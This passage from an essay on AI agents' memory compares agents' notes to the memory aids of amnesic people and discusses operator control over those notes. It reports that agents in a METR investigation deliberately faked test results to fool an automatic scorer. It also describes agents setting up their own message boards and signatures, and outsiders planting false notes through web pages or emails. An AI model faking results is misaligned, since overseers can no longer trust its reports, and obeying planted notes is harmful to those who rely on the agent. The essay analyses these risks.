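A colleague who secretly read Angie's calendar would invade her privacy. If he changed an entry or hid the calendar, he would be taking advantage of her amnesia, even if he meant well. By contrast, an operator can routinely read, edit or withhold an agent's notes. Some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems have interests, but few people think a model has the kind of claim to its notes that Angie has to her calendar.

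This control is also more precise than any control over human memory. DeChant points out that human memories of events depend on many brain regions and change after they form. People could intervene in an artificial memory at many points, such as when the system stores or retrieves an event.

A long project is more likely to succeed if an operator can correct the agent's notes, but its success is then harder to interpret. If an engineer fixes errors in the progress file every evening, the project depends partly on someone with a normal memory, as J.C.'s system of aids may have done. A fair comparison with Angie at work would use an agent whose notes nobody else corrected.

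Deleting notes may not end the behaviour they supported. On 6 July, before the agents in METR's main investigation began their work, OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had used to leave messages, which it says erased everything they had written. It launched new agents on 7 July, and by the next afternoon some of them had begun exchanging messages. They apparently had no notes from the earlier agents, but they had a similar opportunity and probably similar dispositions. OpenAI says agents had been using such message boards in training since May, so training may have put the habit into the weights. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

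Operators can also lose control of the records they rely on. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) included results that agents had deliberately faked. All the examples it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was usually to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. DeChant's rule that agents should not be able to edit their own memories therefore needs technical protection as well as an instruction.

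Outsiders can plant false notes without access to the store, because an agent may read a false statement on a web page or in an email and save it as fact. Leonard's false note misled only him, but a false note in a store that many sessions share could mislead all of them at once.

The agents on the message board ran into this problem even with no outsider involved. One accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. Another observed that anyone could post under any name. Some then began using digital signatures, which are like handwriting that is very hard to forge. An agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching key the agent has published. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, although METR found a case where an agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking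 it.

A signature shows that a message came from whoever holds the private key and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the message is true. An agent that has copied a false claim from a web page in good faith will sign it like any other note.
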